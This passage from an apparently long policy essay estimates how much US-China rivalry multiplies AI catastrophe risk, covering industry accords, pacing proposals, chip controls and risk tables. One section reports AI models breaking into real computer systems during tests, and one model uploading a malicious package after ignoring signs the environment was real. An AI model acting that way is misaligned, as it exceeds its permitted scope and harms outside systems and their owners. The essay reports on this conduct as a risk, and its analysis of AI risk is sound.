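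OpenAI gave up less with this decision than it would have with a long pause, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a stronger commercial reason to fix these faults than it would have for rare, catastrophic ones.

Investors are another source of pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That suggests Altman thought a share sale could make such decisions harder. This pressure would come from shareholders, so it would remain even if relations with China improved.

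### The break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

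The evidence of carelessness is stronger for OpenAI. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More time and attention might have prevented the break-ins if the warnings concerned the weaknesses that caused them.

In Anthropic's case, the known causes are a configuration error and the model's own behaviour. A hurried team is more likely to make such an error, but a careful team can make it too. Several companies had similar failures within a few months, which suggests they shared a poor understanding of how to isolate their models. Running more tests also creates more chances for something to go wrong, so a company that skipped tests could have had fewer incidents while being less safe.

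If haste did contribute, it probably came from commercial pressure. The developers were competing closely for customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of the known causes involves a deadline set by competition with China. State rivalry could have contributed indirectly, since governments want to know how well AI can attack a network, but companies would need to test that ability even if they were worried only about criminals.

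### China as an argument against regulation

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which it presented as a "roadmap to win the race" for "global dominance" in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Politicians have since cited the race as a reason not to regulate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that if the United States "hyper-regulates" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

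Trump, by contrast, told reporters that he would not put "brakes" on AI because the United States was "leading China by a lot" and he wanted to keep it that way, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A large lead would normally make it safer to slow down. If small and large leads are both reasons not to regulate, the size of the lead will not change the policy.

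It is hard to tell how much of this opposition would remain without China. Trump has also called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the Justice Department as an existing safeguard. Neither argument depends on a foreign rival. Some politicians may sincerely fear China, while others may cite it because national security is more persuasive than the profits of AI companies. Voters seem less convinced, as 55% of respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI development would be good.

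The US government has also restrained its own companies for security reasons. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Fear of foreign misuse can therefore lead a government to slow a release as well as oppose regulation.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of controls:

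- internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not mention how fast companies may develop AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

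Audits could still reduce the risk, but Gan's model suggests that faster development could cancel some of the benefit. Suppose the audits led three racing companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Each company would then find it less dangerous to speed up, and would raise the share it spends on making models more capable from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

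Some people in the industry wanted such a rule. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call within a day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had already opposed slowing down.

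In November, Amodei turned the call into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and slower development overall. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

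Anthropic was therefore willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if its American competitors had to wait too. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Anthropic would still lose time to them during the longer wait. This suggests that, over periods of weeks, Anthropic worries more about OpenAI and Google than about China. The evidence is limited, because proposing a law that may never pass is easy, and Amodei also wants export controls that would slow China.

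China matters more to Amodei over longer periods. He opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks rivalry between states limits how far the United States can slow down, while commercial rivalry makes it hard for a single company to slow down at all.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). This objection would apply even if China had no AI industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also distrusts Amodei, but wants stronger public control. He agrees that companies are racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic to the November proposals as chilly.

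These critics have a point, since a leading company can benefit from a rule that stops others from catching up, but such a rule can still lower the risk. Amodei's motives matter less than whether the limits apply equally and whether outsiders can check them.

### Chip controls and talks with China

The United States has been more willing to slow Chinese developers than its own. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip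 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

With a longer lead, the United States would give up less by pausing for safety. But the government would have to choose to pause, and Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going. If the rule pushes China to build its own chips, the United States will also have less influence over China's progress later.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed regulation because it might hamper innovation.

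The two governments had gone a little further at their September summit in Washington, where they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Like the Cold War hotline, the channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not slow AI development. American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a larger agreement, but Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI.

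Trump's explanation for not wanting to work with China is the most direct evidence that state rivalry blocks a common rule. He said he would rather not because "when you're leading, you don't open it up". KSL also reports his concern that cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. Even here, the commercial and national motives overlap, because Trump counts American companies' success as a national victory.

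### What China wants

Chinese government documents describe both international competition and a desire to use AI throughout the economy. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) calls AI a new focus of international competition and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also covers cooperation between civilian and military developers. The council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025) concentrates on adoption, with a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Neither document sets a date for building superintelligence.

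At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He also called for self-reliance in chips and software. A government can worry about accidents and still want to stop depending on a rival for chips.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China, described strategic competition as intensifying but said the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May had made discussions of AI more pragmatic. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry said that all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus. Semafor reports that China is also working to set up a global organisation for AI cooperation.

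These statements are weak evidence that China would accept inspections or a limit on speed. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to cooperate, and calling for human control does not require it to give anything up. But the United States cannot learn what China would accept unless Washington makes an offer.

### Is there a race between states?

People who see a race can point to the US and Chinese governments' subsidies, export controls and talk of leadership. Chinese state media have also described a contest, attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese companies have ambitious goals too. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence.

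Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the idea of a race to superintelligence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the story comes mainly from the United States, that there is little evidence the Chinese state is making a matching effort, and that the story could create the race it describes. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* reaches a similar conclusion about the phrase "arms race", though it also argues that fear for national survival can sometimes encourage cooperation.

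The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a different objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy over decades, not by inventing them first. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, for example, but the United States overtook the other powers partly because it had more engineers who could apply machine tools across many industries. If AI is similar, a six-month lead in the best model matters little, and a government has no good reason to give up safety for it.

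The history may not apply if AI can automate AI research, because a small lead could grow quickly, which never happened with machine tools. But this does not prove that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

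Much of this disagreement is about what the United States and China are racing for. There is good evidence that they are competing over chips, markets and military technology, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. Beliefs about that race can affect the risk of accidents as much as the facts do, because American leaders who think they are in it may refuse to slow down even if China is not racing. In that case, better evidence about China's aims could lower the pressure without ending the wider rivalry.

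### Would a slower America mean a slower China?

If Kokotajlo is right that regulating American developers would slow Chinese ones too, rivalry with China is a weaker reason to avoid regulation than politicians suggest.

A simplified version of Gan's model shows when the argument works. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind and advancing as fast as the Americans. American work provides 80% of their progress, and this contribution shrinks in proportion as the gap narrows. If the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese start to catch up, but then have less to learn from them. The gap settles at about two and a quarter months, and both countries then advance at half speed.

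If American work provides only 40% of China's progress, China can maintain 60% of its present speed through its own research. China then slows down, as Kokotajlo predicts, but it still moves faster than the slowed Americans and overtakes them after about two years. In general, China stays behind only if its own research would move it more slowly than the Americans choose to move.

The real share is unknown. Distillation and the use of American chips abroad support Kokotajlo's claim, but Chinese companies also publish their own methods and train some models entirely on Chinese chips. His claim is probably right for a modest slowdown of a few months, but relying on it for a slowdown of several years would be risky. A slowdown that long would need either an agreement with China or chip controls that continued to work.

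### How far the pressure would fall

If state rivalry ended but commercial rivalry continued, developers would face less pressure in two ways. Directly, they would lose some military customers and political encouragement to hurry, but this effect is probably small because their closest competitors are American. Indirectly, the government would have less reason to reject a common rule. That could matter more, though Sacks's objection and the companies' commercial interests would remain.

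The table gives rough estimates of both effects, based on the assumptions that a binding speed limit would halve the pressure and that there is a 15% chance of one while the rivalry continues. All the inputs are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Direct fall in pressure | Chance of a speed limit without state rivalry | Total expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Middle case | 15% | 35% | 24% |
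| Large effect | 30% | 60% | 47% |

In the middle case, the pressure with rivalry is 100 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.5) = 92.5. Without rivalry it is 85 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.5) = 70.1, which is 24% lower.

A fall of about a quarter is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with a range from just under a tenth to almost half. The estimate would be too high if governments that no longer feared a rival also stopped paying for tests and security. It would be too low if American companies lost much of their lead, because a Chinese competitor would then threaten them over weeks instead of months.

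## Combining the channels into one estimate

The world avoids an AI catastrophe only if it escapes accident, misuse and war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

total risk = 1 − (1 − accident risk) × (1 − misuse risk) × (1 − war risk)

The multiplier is this total with great power competition divided by the total without it. In the main comparison world, companies still compete but the great powers are not rivals. Both totals cover the period to 2100.

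Each number in the calculation is an input (a judgement that the reader can change), a result computed by arithmetic, or a published estimate from a named source.

| Channel | Baseline risk (input) | Factor for rivalry (input) | Risk with rivalry (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5% | 3 | 15% |
| Misuse | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| War | 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% |
| All three (computed) | 7.4% | 2.6 | 18.8% |

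The baseline total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.995, and the total with rivalry is 1 − 0.85 × 0.97 × 0.985. Rivalry therefore multiplies the total by 2.6, which is close to the accident factor because accidents make up about two thirds of the baseline.

Published surveys are only a rough check on these baselines. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risks of 5% to 10%. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that such an answer is an overall probability, which already allows for the chance that countries coordinate. A survey figure therefore probably lies between the risk with rivalry and the risk without it. The general level of the baselines has little effect on the multiplier. Halving all three leaves it at 2.6, and doubling them lowers it only to 2.5 (both computed).

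### Where the factors come from

The accident factor of 3 assumes that rivalry doubles the amount of risky AI development and makes each project 1.5 times as dangerous. The 1.5 is the central guess based on past technology races. The doubling is harder to defend because it is based on an analogy with military spending, and the conduct of AI companies suggests that most of the pressure on them is commercial.

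The central estimate was that ending state rivalry would reduce that pressure by 24%. Rivalry therefore multiplies it by 1/0.76, or about 1.3. Another input is the assumption that risky development grows in proportion to the pressure. The accident factor is then 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2, which replaces the 3 in the middle case.

The multiplier for misuse, 1.5, is the midpoint of the earlier range of 1 to 2. The closest published figure compares rapid with slow AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be 52% higher if progress is rapid ($70 billion) than if it is slow ($46 billion). This is weak support for 1.5 because fraud is a poor guide to the risk of mass killing.

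The war factor of 3 is close to the ratio of 3.2 in Sample's data on arms races, but that pattern disappeared among major states after 1945. Clare's *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022) is a better guide to the size of the risk. It estimates a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster due to great power war, and the midpoint, 1.5%, matches the war risk in the table. The match is partly luck, because Clare's estimate includes weapons other than AI but leaves out wars that kill a large share of humanity without threatening its long-term future. The factor stays at 3 because there is no clear reason to raise or lower it.

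### Low, middle and high cases

The low and high cases use the ends of the earlier ranges for pressure, danger per project and misuse. Rivalry has no effect on the war risk in the low case and raises it to 3% in the high case, close to the 3.2% that Clare's midpoints give for a century with a great power war.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of risky development (input) | × 1.1 | × 1.3 | × 1.9 |
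| Danger per project (input) | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Accident factor (computed, rounded) | 1.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Misuse factor (input) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| War factor (input) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total risk with rivalry (computed) | 7.9% | 14.0% | 34.8% |
| **Multiplier (computed)** | **1.1** | **1.9** | **4.7** |

The high case combines several pessimistic judgements, so it is less likely than any one of them. It also multiplies probabilities directly. Multiplying hazards is more accurate for large risks, and doing so lowers the high case's multiplier to 4.3 but hardly changes the other two.

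The accident factor has the most influence. If the war factor were 10 instead of 3, the middle multiplier would rise only from 1.9 to 2.3. If rivalry made accidents a fifth less likely, for example because governments paid for better security, and the misuse and war factors kept their middle values, the multiplier would still be 1.1. It would fall to 0.87 if rivalry also had no effect on misuse or war.

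### What a factor of ten would take

Ten times the baseline total is 73.7%. If misuse rises to 3% and war to 1.5%, as in the middle case, the accident risk must be

1 − (1 − 0.737)/(0.97 × 0.985) = 72%

That is more than 14 times the 5% baseline, or about 25 times as much cumulative hazard. War can't plausibly make up the difference, because with the middle factors for accidents and misuse, the risk of a catastrophic war would have to rise from 0.5% to 70%, a factor of 140.

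Two published comparisons come close to the necessary rise in hazard. In Gan's model of three companies, the risk is 75% in a race and 5.8% under a common rule with no limit on delay, so racing multiplies the hazard by 23. Greenblatt's range from 7% to 75% implies a factor of 19. Applying these factors to the accident baseline used here gives overall multipliers of 9.6 and 8.7 (computed).

But both comparisons include much more than state rivalry. To use Gan's figure as the effect of rivalry, we would have to assume that governments would keep a strict rule in place for years if they were not rivals. The next table applies different probabilities of such a rule to Gan's two published risks.

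| Chance of a rule with rivalry (input) | Chance without rivalry (input) | Multiplier (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 0% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 0% | 90% | 5.9 |
| 0% | 98% | 10 |

The first row uses the chances from the earlier middle estimate of pressure. A tenfold effect requires that a rule be almost impossible while the rivalry lasts and almost certain without it, and that safety research keep making AI safer for several years.

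A low baseline makes a factor of ten easier to reach. If all three baselines were a fifth as large, accident risk would have to rise from 1% to 14%. That is still a factor of about fourteen, but the hazard would grow 15-fold instead of 25-fold, and the final risk would be much lower.

### Uncertainty about the baseline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Uncertainty about whether AI is easy or hard to make safe is therefore reasonable, and it lowers the multiplier.

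Suppose there are two equally likely worlds: an easy one, where rivalry raises the risk from 1% to 10%, and a hard one, where it raises the risk from 80% to 96%. The average risk is 40.5% without rivalry and 53% with it, so the overall multiplier is 1.3, even though rivalry multiplies the risk by ten in the easy world.

The two factors, 10 in the easy world and 1.2 in the hard world, should be weighted by each world's share of the baseline risk. The easy world contributes only 1 of the 81 points of baseline risk, so its factor should get 1/81 of the weight, far less than it gets in the simple average of 5.6. The hard world contributes nearly all of the baseline, and its factor can't be large because a probability can't exceed 100%. Rivalry still does more harm in the hard world, where it adds 16 percentage points, compared with 9 in the easy world.

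| Chance that AI is easy to make safe (input) | Average baseline (computed) | Average risk with rivalry (computed) | Multiplier (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.5% | 53.0% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 8.9% | 18.6% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 1.8% | 10.9% | 6.1 |

Even someone who is 90% sure that AI is easy to make safe should report a multiplier of only about 2.

The same problem affects the middle case. Its 5% accident baseline could come from a 95% chance that the risk is 1% and a 5% chance that it is 80%. If rivalry doubles the hazard in both worlds, the average accident risk rises from 5.0% to 6.7%, a factor of 1.35 instead of 2. The overall multiplier then drops from 1.9 to 1.5. The middle case therefore assumes that the accident risk averages 5% and that it is not concentrated in a few very dangerous worlds.

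### Changing the comparison world

The multiplier also changes if we keep the middle case's 14.0% as the risk in the actual world but compare it with a different baseline. Three of the alternative baselines come from published models.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, compares a race between two teams with the choice of a planner who weighs economic growth against survival. Each unit of AI use adds growth but also about a 1% risk. In one example, the leader has a small advantage and uses 139 units, because using fewer would tempt its rival to overtake. The planner would use 40, so racing multiplies the hazard by about 3.5 and raises the total risk from 33% to 75%. If its advantage were twice as large, the leader could use 40 units and still win, so racing would add no risk.

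The other two ratios come from Gan. A common rule with at most 12 months of delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which divides the hazard by 2.2. A common rule with no limit on delay lowers Gan's smaller starting risk from 25% to 3.8%, which divides the hazard by 7.4. The table applies these ratios to the middle case's 10% accident risk.

| Comparison world | Accident risk there | Total risk there (computed) | Multiplier (computed) |
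|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry continues but adds no risk of war | 10% | 13.1% | 1.1 |
| Companies compete, states are not rivals | 5% | 7.4% | 1.9 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 4.7% | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| A single planner | 3.0% | 5.4% | 2.6 |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 1.4% | 3.9% | 3.6 |

The accident risks in the first two rows are inputs, and those in the last three are computed from the published ratios. Misuse and war stay at their baselines, except for misuse in the first row, which stays at 3%.

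The first row agrees with Ord's 1.1 for a century without great power war. In the last row, the total stays well above the accident risk because slower development leaves the risks of misuse and war in place. A deal that also reduced those risks would give a larger multiplier.

The last row is also the least reliable. In Gan's model, companies would not choose to spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable if the risk from racing were below about 12%. The accident risk here is 10%, so the row applies the model's ratio outside that range.

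### The share of pressure that comes from states

The models of racing offer another way to estimate the accident factor. Suppose that racing by companies and states together multiplies the hazard by *R*, and that states supply a share *s* of the pressure. If the effects of the two pressures multiply, state rivalry accounts for a factor of *R* to the power *s*. For example, if racing raised the hazard 16-fold and states supplied a quarter of the pressure, rivalry would account for a factor of 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

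The values of *R* below are computed from the risks published by Currie and Gan. The three shares are low, middle and high estimates of how much the pressure would fall without state rivalry. Each entry is a computed accident factor.

| Effect of all racing on the hazard (*R*) | States supply 8% | 24% | 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (two teams and a planner) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 7.4 (common rule, lower hazard) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
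| 23 (common rule, higher hazard) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The middle column runs from 1.3 to 2.1, so the accident factor of 2 is towards the upper end of what this method supports. An accident factor of 1.6 would lower the middle multiplier from 1.9 to 1.6. Even the largest entry, 4.4, is far below the 14 needed for a tenfold multiplier.

State rivalry could also keep another competitor in the race, for example through subsidies. In Gan's model, a race between two companies has a 53% risk, compared with 75% for three and 81% for four. A third company therefore multiplies the risk by 1.4, and a fourth by less than 1.1. The United States already has three companies at the frontier, so in this model another would add relatively little risk.

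### When the channels are not independent

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a single race raises the risks of war and loss of control together, because it weakens safety practices, encourages states to automate nuclear decisions, and makes them less certain who is stronger. If this is right, the worlds with the most accidents may also have the most wars, and the formula's assumption of independence is wrong.

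In the middle case, dependence between the channels makes little difference to the multiplier if it is equally strong with and without rivalry. If the channels overlap completely, so that misuse and war are fatal only in worlds where an accident would be too, the total risk is 10% with rivalry and 5% without it, which gives a multiplier of 2.0. If the channels never overlap, the totals are 14.5% and 7.5%, and the multiplier is 1.9.

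Overlap between the channels affects the multiplier more if rivalry changes how much they overlap. If the channels are independent in the comparison world but overlap completely under rivalry, the multiplier falls to 1.4. In the reverse case, it rises to 2.9. Both extremes are unlikely, but they bound how far overlap alone can move the result.

An otherwise survivable accident could also start a war. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Suppose such an event has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophic war between rivals and no chance between friendly states. This adds about one percentage point to the total risk and raises the multiplier from 1.9 to 2.0. If the chance of escalation were 10%, the multiplier would be 2.6. Crisis communications between Washington and Beijing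 could lower the multiplier by making escalation less likely.

When one channel triggers another, we can assign the catastrophe to whichever cause comes first, as Gan does for a race with a foreign follower. The leading country's systems would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe on their own. When both countries race, the total risk is 80%, but the leader's systems account for only 67 percentage points of it because the follower sometimes causes a catastrophe first.
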